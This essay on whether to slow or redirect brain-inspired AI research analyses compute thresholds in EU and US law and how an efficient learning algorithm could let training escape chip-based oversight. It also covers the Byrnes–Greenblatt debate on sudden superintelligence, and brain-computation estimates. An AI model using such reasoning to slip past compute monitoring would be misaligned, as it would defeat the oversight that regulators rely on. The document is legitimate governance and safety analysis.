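# Slowing or Steering Brain-Inspired AI Research Before an Efficient Learning Algorithm Is Found

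## The proposal and the ideas behind it

Brain-inspired AI research (NeuroAI for short) uses findings about brains to design AI systems. The name also covers neuroscientists' use of AI models to explain brains, but nobody is proposing to slow that work. The field exists largely because people learn from far less data than today's AI models need, and perhaps with far less computation, and engineers want to know how. Some people who work on AI safety would prefer that this not be discovered yet. Governments have begun to oversee AI by monitoring the large stocks of chips used to train it, and a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's might let somebody train powerful AI without such a stock. The proposal is therefore that funders, journals, researchers and governments slow this line of research, or steer it elsewhere, before anyone finds such an algorithm.

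In practice, the question would come up when a foundation decides whether to fund a grant application. Suppose a team of neuroscientists and engineers asks for five years of funding to work out how the cortex learns. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, and perception, planning and language depend on it. The team wants to understand its learning procedure well enough to run it on a computer. If they succeed, somebody might train a general AI on a few chips.

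Real scientists are asking for much the same thing. The US National Science Foundation convened about seventy researchers and program managers in August 2025, and Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) turned the discussions into a research roadmap, *NeuroAI and Beyond*. Within five years they want AI systems with several memories that work at different speeds, as the brain's do. Within twenty they want a machine that matches the performance of today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt. They object to the cost of today's AI partly because it limits control of the technology to the few private organizations that can afford it. They therefore see wider access as a benefit, while people who want to slow the research fear it.

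A successful cortex project might lead to brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence), a general AI whose learning and motivation work on the same principles as the human brain's. Brain-like AGI differs from whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of one particular person's brain on a computer. Emulation relies much more on connectomics, the mapping of the connections between neurons.

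### Training compute, and two ways to be efficient

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. Before training, the parameters are random, and so is the output. The training program gives the model an example, such as a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words.

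Each of those corrections costs a known amount of arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Third Way, a Washington think tank, compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. For language models engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of words in the training data

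Strictly, the last term counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is roughly two operations per parameter to make the guess and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The amount of data is only one term in that product, so a learner can need little data and still need a lot of computation. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and compute efficiency is how little computation it needs. For example, a program could look for the rule behind the numbers 2, 5, 10, 17 by trying every possible formula in an alphabet of twenty mathematical symbols, shortest first, until one fits. It needs only those four numbers to arrive at n² + 1, so its sample efficiency is very high. But its compute efficiency is very low, because finding a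 rule that takes ten symbols to write down could mean trying ten trillion formulas, and each further symbol multiplies that number by twenty.

The difference matters here because the everyday observation about people concerns data. A child learns to recognize dogs from a handful of examples, as Zador and colleagues point out, but the child's brain may still do a lot of computation on each one. They also describe how the hippocampus, which records individual episodes quickly, replays its activity during sleep so that the cortex can absorb the memories gradually. This replay seems to use extra computation to learn more from the same experience.

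The brain runs on about 20 watts, but power use doesn't measure the number of operations. A chip that keeps its memory beside its processors could perform the same number of operations as a conventional chip with much less power. The roadmap's machine might therefore run on under a kilowatt either by performing fewer operations or by using less power for each one. Only the first could bring it below the limit in a law that counts operations, but either would make it harder to detect from its electricity use.

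### Why governments count operations

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking or restricting the chips and data centers needed to train it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why chips are convenient to govern. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in one data center with a heavy power supply. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a buyer, which is hardly possible with data, an algorithm or a finished model. Computing operations are easy to count and report. A few companies dominate several steps of the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits. A regulator who can track chips can therefore see who is building large models and influence who is able to build them.

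The European Union applies closer scrutiny to general-purpose models above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to Third Way, the European Commission may also designate a model below the threshold for this scrutiny, case by case, based on its capabilities. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, examine the model, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

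American measures use a figure ten times as high. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026), and defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart*, 2026). The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run (Singer and Phillips-Robins, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not limit how large a model anyone may train.

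New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, is not yet in force. The amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original act also covered any model derived from a frontier model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the distillation clause. That clause was the only part of the definition that could have covered a capable model made with little computation.

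Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026 (KPMG, 2026), and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies these three states as the ones that have enacted oversight of frontier models. In Congress, a House draft would set state AI laws aside for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

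### What a thousandfold saving would do

An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. If a new algorithm reached the same capability with a thousandth of the computation, 10^23 operations, the run would take the same 100 days on about 29 chips, which fit in four ordinary servers.

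That run is a thousand times below the American threshold and a hundred times below the European one. Legislators could lower the threshold to 10^23, but it would then cover many harmless models that use older, less efficient methods, and regulators would still have to find the four servers. California's revenue test would exempt a small group however much computation it used. The Commission would formally keep its power to designate a model by its capabilities, but it would first have to learn that the model exists, which the visibility of large data centers was meant to make possible. Restricting chip sales would not help much either, because a buyer needs only twenty-nine chips and millions already exist. People who study this problem use the term "hardware overhang" for a stock of chips so much larger than a new algorithm needs that whoever has the chips can scale up at once.

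California lawmakers anticipated a mild version of this problem and required a yearly report, starting in 2027, on whether the law's thresholds need updating. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that as efficiency improves, more capable and riskier models could fall below the threshold.

In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the AI company Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to a Chinese news item, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, though he said that compute remains an important foundation of AI research. He also said that a 10^26 threshold by itself can miss capable models. Anthropic has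 recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

On the forum LessWrong a pseudonymous writer, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, drew the consequence for international agreements. One such plan had assumed that researchers could safely publish algorithmic advances as long as inspectors monitored every cluster big enough to exploit them. If small clusters are enough, that assumption goes. (A reply pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its 2026 models and is consistent with its strongest ones having used more.)

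Thresholds based on operation counts are as fragile as the proposal's supporters say. But none of these disclosures credits neuroscience with the savings, so the thresholds are already eroding without brain-inspired research. A foundation that declines to fund the cortex team therefore protects them only from a sudden collapse, and only if cortex research would have caused it.

### Differential technological development

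The reasoning behind the proposal is older than any of these laws. In the 2002 essay *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom started from the premise that it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bostrom thought bans are hardest to enforce fully when a technology needs neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. But people can influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

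Bostrom's remark about materials and plants fits AI well. Training a frontier model today requires chips that only a few factories can make, so governments have some hope of controlling the technology. They would have little hope of controlling it if someone found a sufficiently efficient learning algorithm. So if such an algorithm is possible, the time to influence it is before anyone finds it.

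But the principle does not by itself determine whether AI should be sped up or slowed down. In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and because people would have to face its own dangers eventually. A foundation officer who agreed could apply differential technological development and still fund the cortex team.

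Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, reworked the idea for people who set research policy. They draw on climate policy, where governments brought low-emission technologies forward and so reduced the harm from the technologies they replaced. They assess a portfolio of technologies to identify which increase a particular risk and which reduce it, whether by defending against it, making the risky technology safer, or substituting for that technology. A funder or regulator may then delay the technologies that increase the risk and advance those that reduce it. They offer this as one lens among several and do not intend it to replace wider oversight of innovation. It works only if somebody can anticipate what a technology will do and can also change when it arrives. They conclude only that both are "sometimes viable", and brain-inspired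 research is a hard test because it is rarely clear from a paper on synapses which algorithm the work will lead to.

### Two parts of the brain

The usual suggestion for where to redirect the field comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two subsystems in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first, and it acquires its skills within a lifetime. The rest, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. The genome specifies most of it, and it sends the learning subsystem reward signals based on innate drives such as hunger, avoidance of pain and the social instincts. Byrnes suggests that a squirrel's cortex and a person's run vaguely similar learning algorithms and end up with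 different skills largely because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts. In this view, efficient learning, which Byrnes expects to need little computation, comes from the learning subsystem, while whatever makes people care about one another is in the steering subsystem. Byrnes does not expect developers to give an AI human social instincts by default, because somebody would first have to find out how those instincts work.

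### The levers

Funding is the most direct way to slow or steer the research, because no legislature has to act and refusing a grant now affects results several years away. The foundation can decline the cortex application, attach conditions to it, or spend the money on another subject. Governments are involved mostly as funders of academic science. Funders also control more than the choice of topic. In their roadmap, Zador and colleagues ask for fellowships that place AI-trained scientists in neuroscience laboratories for one to three years, affordable access to chip fabrication, and money that supports several laboratories at once. Withholding these would slow the field without banning any line of study.

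Publication restraint applies later, once somebody already has the knowledge. Researchers can withhold a result, or the details others would need to reproduce it, and journals and conferences can decline to publish it. Publishing something that should have been withheld cannot be undone. Bostrom observed that once many people share a secret or a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard. An algorithm short enough to describe in a paper spreads more easily than most secrets or technologies.

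The remaining way to slow or steer the research is through norms, the shared expectations among researchers about which problems a responsible person works on and whom they tell about the work. Zador and colleagues want researchers in the field to establish norms and safeguards now, while the community is still small. The hazards they list are machines that can physically hurt people, systems that manipulate their users' emotions, and the difficulty of certifying a device that keeps learning after it is sold. They treat efficient training as a goal and do not list it as a hazard.

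Any of these measures can be used to slow the field or to redirect it. Slowing it means that less of the work gets done, or that it gets done later. Redirecting it means that the same people and money go to a different question, as when the foundation tells the cortex team that it will fund five years of work on the hypothalamus instead. Redirection provokes less opposition and could leave a country's neuroscience budget intact. But it is harder for the funder, who must be right about which question is dangerous and which is better, and must hope that work on the better question doesn't also help answer the dangerous one.

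Brain research is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate benefits but its results could also enable serious harm. Often a single project has both. The roadmap proposes building a computer model of a primate brain within ten years, based on a map of the brain's connections. The model is intended as a source of architectural ideas for AI, but the roadmap also suggests that simplified versions of the model's circuits could help with Parkinson's disease and epilepsy.

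Refusing a project in one place may only move the work elsewhere. Displacement is the share of restrained research that other people, firms or countries do anyway. If it is close to 100%, a foundation that refuses a project gives up its influence over the work and gains almost no time.

### The evidence that bears on the decision

Most of the relevant evidence concerns one of the two conditions that Sandbrink and colleagues set, foresight and influence over timing. On foresight, theoretical arguments can explain how a compute-light algorithm might appear and why acting early might be better than acting late, but they cannot establish that such an algorithm exists. Measurements of brains and machines help estimate the gap between them in data and, separately, in computation. Neuroscience's past contributions to AI bear on the more basic question of whether findings about brains lead to working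 algorithms often enough to justify restraining the research. Comparison with other paths to general AI matters because slowing the brain-like path would favor the others, which could be worse.

On timing, funding records show who pays for this research and could therefore stop paying. Past attempts to steer science with public money, and past decisions by journals, conferences and individual researchers to withhold results, give some idea of how well these methods work, though the examples come from other sciences. Studies of unilateral restraint help estimate how much research would move elsewhere, including to other countries, if only some groups held back.

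The medical question is whether a funder can slow research on learning algorithms without giving up some treatments for brain disease. The biology of innate drives matters because there is little point in inviting the cortex team to work on the hypothalamus unless the circuits there are distinct enough to study and simple enough to understand in time.

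## The theoretical case for acting early, and the objections

Steven Byrnes makes the most developed argument that an efficient algorithm could arrive suddenly. His two-part picture of the brain also underlies the idea of redirecting the field. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025, with additions from July 2026) describes a small group with few chips and little money that works on an obscure kind of AI and reaches superintelligence almost without warning. Byrnes defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people do in essentially every field. He doesn't expect to convert skeptics, and he estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance think today's kind of AI will develop smoothly into superintelligence.

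### A cheap algorithm that nobody has found

Byrnes regards the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm, spread over about 100 million repeating units. Each unit has roughly six layers with their own types of neuron. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of contradictory theories of what the layers do, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models with no practical use. Yet the instructions for a human brain fit in a rather small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. People used that one brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that no one has discovered yet. He thinks that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems that dominate AI today, don't have it.

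The cortex proves that a physical system can learn this well from one person's experience, but not that the algorithm is easy to find or would run efficiently on a chip. A funder who accepted only this would expect the algorithm to be found eventually but have no particular reason to hurry. Byrnes's own guess in 2025 was 5 to 25 years.

The reason to act early is that Byrnes expects training to need little computation. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train an AI from scratch to human level, with a thousandth of the computation that went into the LLMs of 2022. A thousandth of the computation for OpenAI's GPT-4 would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a five-thousandth of the American threshold and a five-hundredth of the European one. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. (At the rate assumed earlier, ten H100s would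 need about two months, so his figures agree only roughly.) If he is right, tracking chips would reveal little, as with the 29-chip run described earlier, so governments would have to act before the algorithm is found.

If Byrnes's figure is a thousand times too low, that conclusion fails, because training would take as much computation as GPT-4 did (nearly 6,000 H100s running for 100 days) and a government could still find the developer after the discovery. Byrnes does not defend the figure in this essay, and he says it rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, puts human-level training at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, or 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure.

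Byrnes also expects that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of work to get from a "clearly relevant" new method to superintelligence. He calls a method clearly relevant when many people believe it will soon lead to AGI, or when it does intellectual work that LLMs can't. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research in the same gap. Byrnes explains the difference by arguing that LLMs became useful quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like learner has to work out its understanding for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more. He thinks anything that could stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence would already have stopped it from becoming impressive.

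At his upper figure, a team of fifteen could cross the gap in two years, which is also the longest he expects it to take. At the lower end, a single training run would pass both marks within about a week. A foundation that waits for a striking demonstration before reconsidering its grants would then be too late.

Byrnes also expects training to be so cheap that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence once somebody publishes or leaks the method. That would rule out the kind of agreement that a few AI companies might reach about LLMs. A group that kept the algorithm secret and had a long lead could choose to go slowly, but Byrnes thinks this would gain months at best.

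The proposal to slow brain research depends most on the claim that training would need little computation. If the last stretch of research were short but training needed a huge cluster, governments could still intervene at the data center. If training needed little computation but the last stretch took ten years, people would see the danger coming, but they would have to restrict the spread of ideas because restricting chips would no longer work. Neuroscience papers are a matter for AI governance only if the claim about computation is true, and Byrnes's essay offers less support for it than for any other part of the argument.

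### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would presumably have found it by now, because it would make so much money. Byrnes concedes that lucrative technologies rarely go undiscovered for years and then suddenly give people a large new capability, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He thinks it is probably just hard, and adds that a hard problem can still have a proof that looks elegant in hindsight.

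The Riemann hypothesis was open until November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Byrnes's narrow point still holds. A proof existed even though more than a century of fame, and later a million-dollar prize, had not been enough to produce one. The long failure to understand the cortex is likewise poor evidence that it holds no simple algorithm.

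The episode also fits his expectation that a breakthrough may give little warning. The Riemann hypothesis holds that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had gradually raised the share they could prove to lie there to 41.6%, as Anthropic recounted in August 2026. That month Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as no closer to a solution than before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof in the 2040s as late as July and around 2035 just before the announcement. Many forecasters there don't update their entries, so they probably expected a proof somewhat sooner than those dates. The slow rise to 41.6% gave no hint that a full proof would come within months.

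The record on elegance is mixed so far. According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the original proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Five days later Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) then gave a short derivation for human readers, but did not derive one of the bounds it needs. The length of a proof is only loosely like the compute needed to run an algorithm. But a bulky first version that others then shrink is closer to what Byrnes's critics expect of AI than to what he expects, except that here the shrinking took less than a week.

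The example does weaken Byrnes's case in another way. The hypothesis was hard for people, yet Alpöge's timeline of the work with Claude covers only about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. So decades of failure by neuroscientists are now weaker evidence than they were about how long it will take to understand the cortex.

### If language models get there first

Slowing brain research would matter much less if LLMs reached superintelligence before anyone understood the cortex. Byrnes says they never will, whatever developers add to them, but chooses not to argue for this in the essay. As an example of what they lack, he says no LLM could write a business plan, found a company and build it to a billion dollars in annual revenue with no human help. When a reader objected that hardly any human could either, Byrnes replied that he had picked an extreme case to show how much ability lies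 beyond what benchmarks test.

Other critics expect LLMs to discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expected LLMs to help only as software libraries and search engines do. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2025, and one commenter under his essay reported that a leading model's attempts at nontrivial proofs failed at least 95% of the time. But Alpöge now writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Finding a learning algorithm is different from proving a theorem, because Lean can check a proof but only training runs can show whether an algorithm learns. Byrnes thinks those runs would need little compute, which is also what makes the discovery dangerous. If he is right, an AI could test a great many candidates, which would make it easier for LLMs to find the algorithm.

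Byrnes's second answer is that he isn't sure he cares who finds the algorithm, because he is writing about what happens afterward. A funder has to care, because declining the cortex application slows the applicants but not an LLM that works from the existing literature. Byrnes puts that literature at about 100,000 papers on how the brain works, and he expects developers to draw on it rapidly once they have the broad outline.

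### Whether weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied at length under the essay, thinks any new method would first appear in a weak and inefficient form. Developers would run it on very large clusters, combine it with LLMs and train it on human text, whether or not brains learn that way. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Chess and Go programs took many years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Even for AlphaZero, Greenblatt estimates, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times more computation. If Greenblatt is right, the foundation would get its warning, and during that year the new method would be running in data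 centers that governments can monitor.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help a brain-like learner. A smart listener who doesn't understand a remark asks what it means, whereas an LLM in training becomes more likely to make the same remark in the same setting. Byrnes thinks building this habit into a person would hinder understanding. He also can't think of an obstacle that would let the method do impressive things yet keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt suggests that the obstacle could be efficiency, because the first versions might need a thousand times more computation than a brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a good deal of research. By the usual account, LLMs became more efficient through a long series of improvements. Byrnes replied in July 2026 that this account is somewhat misleading, and that whatever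 truth it has comes from LLMs' reliance on data and computation, which brain-like AGI would not share.

Another commenter suggested that the cortex might depend on twenty separate innovations, each hard to work out. The commenter argued that because evolution proceeds by small steps, each innovation must have been useful when it appeared, so an AI with only some of them should be useful too. Byrnes answered that such an AI would not yet do anything that LLMs can't, so nobody would notice it. I see no flaw in the commenter's biology, but it concerns usefulness to an animal, whereas a new AI method has to compete with LLMs. As LLMs improve, a brain-like method must be further developed before it attracts attention, so less development remains between the first warning and superintelligence.

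In 2025 Greenblatt estimated about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. Byrnes describes a broader event that could take two years. Greenblatt also estimated about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress. A foundation officer could agree with Greenblatt on nearly everything and still think 10% is high enough to plan for.

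### What Byrnes would restrain

Byrnes wants attempts to reverse-engineer the cortex to keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making brain-like AGI safe. He has almost no hope of stopping the research by regulation. He thinks the most important work is done by researchers who "play with toy models" and post their papers and code online, and that regulating them is so unlikely that discussing it wastes time. He recalls that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

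He also worries that campaigns against AI help researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful, because most campaigns attack LLMs and these researchers can agree with the criticisms. Byrnes notes that such researchers already describe their work in safety-related terms, such as "controllability" and "robustness", and he believes that most of them are sincere. The roadmap by Zador and colleagues, for example, uses the cost of today's AI as a reason to fund brain-inspired alternatives. A volunteer for the campaign group PauseAI objected that its message is about increasingly capable AI of any kind. Another commenter feared that limits on computation would push AI companies to look for more efficient algorithms.

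This pessimism doesn't apply directly to grants, but a researcher with a toy model and a few graphics cards may not need a grant. Funders have more influence over work that requires laboratories, animals and brain maps, so the value of their restraint depends on whether the algorithm comes from that kind of work or from inexpensive experiments on toy models.

### Chips that accumulate during a delay

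Delay could also make the eventual discovery more dangerous. Factories would keep making chips in the meantime, so a later discoverer would have a larger hardware overhang to exploit. For example, if the world's stock of chips doubled every year, a five-year delay would multiply it by 32, and a developer with access to the same share of it could start with 32 million copies of the new AI instead of one million. Cheaper chips would also let more people search for the algorithm. One commenter estimated in 2025 that a training run with roughly the computation of a human lifetime cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Byrnes said that today's chips would work well enough for the new algorithm after some adaptation of the software.

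The extra chips matter more if the supply of chips limits the pace of AI progress after the discovery. Byrnes already expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs, in which case thirty times more would change little. In Greenblatt's view, the early versions are inefficient, so a larger stock would speed them up considerably. But inefficient versions need large clusters, which governments can monitor, so there is less reason to restrain neuroscience. The objection is strongest between these two cases, if the first version needs perhaps a few hundred chips, which are easy to overlook today and will be easier to obtain in five years.

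Cannell, who thinks a sudden takeoff unlikely, replies that each year of hardware growth without one also makes people and their existing AI systems more capable, and so harder for a new AI to overpower. Byrnes replies that safety researchers need the time more than anyone else. Alignment is the problem of giving an AI the motivations its developers intend. Byrnes thinks that once the new AIs are good enough to help with it, inventing superintelligence will be much easier for them than solving alignment, so the safety work has to come first.

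But a delay helps safety researchers only if they use it. If nearly all of them work on LLMs, as Byrnes says, a year's delay adds few person-years of work on the safety of brain-like AGI. A foundation could make the year more useful by spending the cortex team's money on that safety work.

### A small model of the decision

A simple formula brings these disagreements together:

net benefit of restraint = p × d × v − b

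Here p is the chance that brain-inspired research would find an algorithm that needs little compute before anyone reaches superintelligence another way. The number of years restraint would delay that discovery, after allowing for work that moves elsewhere, is d. The value of one year of delay, v, includes the gain in safety minus the harm from extra chips. The last term, b, is the value of the benefits lost, which are mostly medical.

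To put v in dollars, suppose a year of preparation lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, and avoiding the catastrophe is worth $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. Then v is $100 billion. Suppose also that restraint across the whole field would cost $10 billion in lost benefits. I chose the two sets of illustrative numbers below to resemble the two outlooks. Neither Byrnes nor Greenblatt proposed them.

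| Illustrative inputs | Closer to Byrnes | Closer to Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a compute-light algorithm exists | 80% | 40% |
| If so, chance that no other route reaches superintelligence first | 75% | 25% |
| If so, chance that brain research is what finds it | 50% | 50% |
| p (the product of these) | 30% | 5% |
| d | 1 year | 3 months |
| p × d × v | $30 billion | $1.25 billion |
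| b | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Net benefit | +$20 billion | −$8.75 billion |

Both columns use the same values for a year of delay and for the lost benefits, so people can agree about ethics and medicine and still reach opposite conclusions. With these values, restraint is worthwhile if p × d exceeds a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The overhang lowers v, the value of a year of delay. In the Byrnes column, the harm from extra chips could cancel two-thirds of that value before restraint stopped being worthwhile. If the harm exceeded the value, delay would be harmful even if no medical benefits were lost. The formula also treats the routes to superintelligence as equally safe, but v would be higher if brain-like AGI were harder to align than the other routes.

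Reasoning alone can establish how these inputs fit together, but not their values. How efficiently a chip could run the cortex's kind of learning has to be measured. The 50% in both columns is a placeholder for an estimate based on neuroscience's record of producing algorithms that work. The value of d depends on who would take over the work that a funder declined.

For a single grant, d matters even more. Suppose that refusing the cortex team would sacrifice $20 million of other benefits. With v at $100 billion a year, the refusal breaks even if it delays the discovery by about six hours in the Byrnes column, or a day and a half in the Greenblatt column. Both delays are short, but no foundation could tell even the longer one from no delay at all. If another laboratory does the same work on the same schedule, the refusal loses $20 million of benefits without delaying the discovery.

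## Measurements of how efficiently brains and machines learn

The argument for refusing the cortex team depends heavily on how much computation a brain-like learner would need, which nobody has measured. But researchers can count neurons, synapses and words, and track how quickly AI developers reduce the computation needed for training. These rough counts suggest that a person needs about a hundred thousand times less text than a leading language model, but perhaps only a hundred times less computation.

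### Counting the brain's operations

Byrnes and many others start from an estimate from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts. He asked how many operations a second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. The minimum could be lower. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough, but not how few a better design would need.

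The method Carlsmith (2020) trusts most in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* counts the signals between brain cells. Neurons send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another across junctions called synapses. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) for the effect of each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. His best guess is that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much.

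A second method takes a piece of the brain that engineers can already imitate and scales it up. The results depend heavily on the imitation. An old estimate for the retina, which assumes that it only detects edges and motion, implies 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's actual output imply 10^16 to 10^20. A third method uses physics. Erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy, so a 20-watt brain at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. (Carlsmith mentions a fourth, based on how much information moves around the brain, but hasn't checked those estimates.)

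Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean toward low figures.

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 by the age of thirty. Carlsmith's figures are for running a finished system, and he doesn't multiply them over a lifetime himself. He points out that training a system takes far more computation than running it. The lifetime total would estimate the computation needed for training only if a machine could learn as much as a person does from the same amount of computation.

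| Brain's computation per second | Total over 10^9 seconds | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP (low end of the spike count) | 10^22 FLOP | 3 |
| 10^14 FLOP (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10^23 FLOP | 29 |
| 10^15 FLOP (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^24 FLOP | 290 |
| 10^17 FLOP (high end of the spike count) | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| 10^21 FLOP (Carlsmith's outer limit) | 10^30 FLOP | 290 million |

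The central figure for a human lifetime is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than a hundred times that amount. If the brain performs 10^17 operations a second, they used no more computation than a person does. The comparison is loose, because a thirty-year-old and a language model are good at different things, but it gives little support to the common belief that the brain must learn with far less computation. The figure of 290 chips is close to the middle case described earlier, where the objection about accumulating chips is strongest.

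### Byrnes's gaming card

Byrnes defends his lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gives a 75% chance that one PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card that performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He defines "human-level" as being as good at inventing science as the mathematician John von Neumann. His estimate allows researchers about three years to make the algorithm efficient.

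He starts from Carlsmith's spike count and assumes 10^14 synapses, low firing rates and one operation per spike, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. He then argues that engineers who understood the cortex's algorithm would write it directly for a chip instead of imitating neurons, which might save another factor of a hundred. He compares this to emulating a 1990 games console, which ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to make an exact emulator run on a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

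The console example shows that exact imitation can be wasteful, but even the rough emulators needed a machine eight times as fast as the console. One operation per spike is already a very rough imitation of a neuron, so it isn't clear that the computation could be cut by another factor of a hundred. Byrnes says he gives no justification for that factor.

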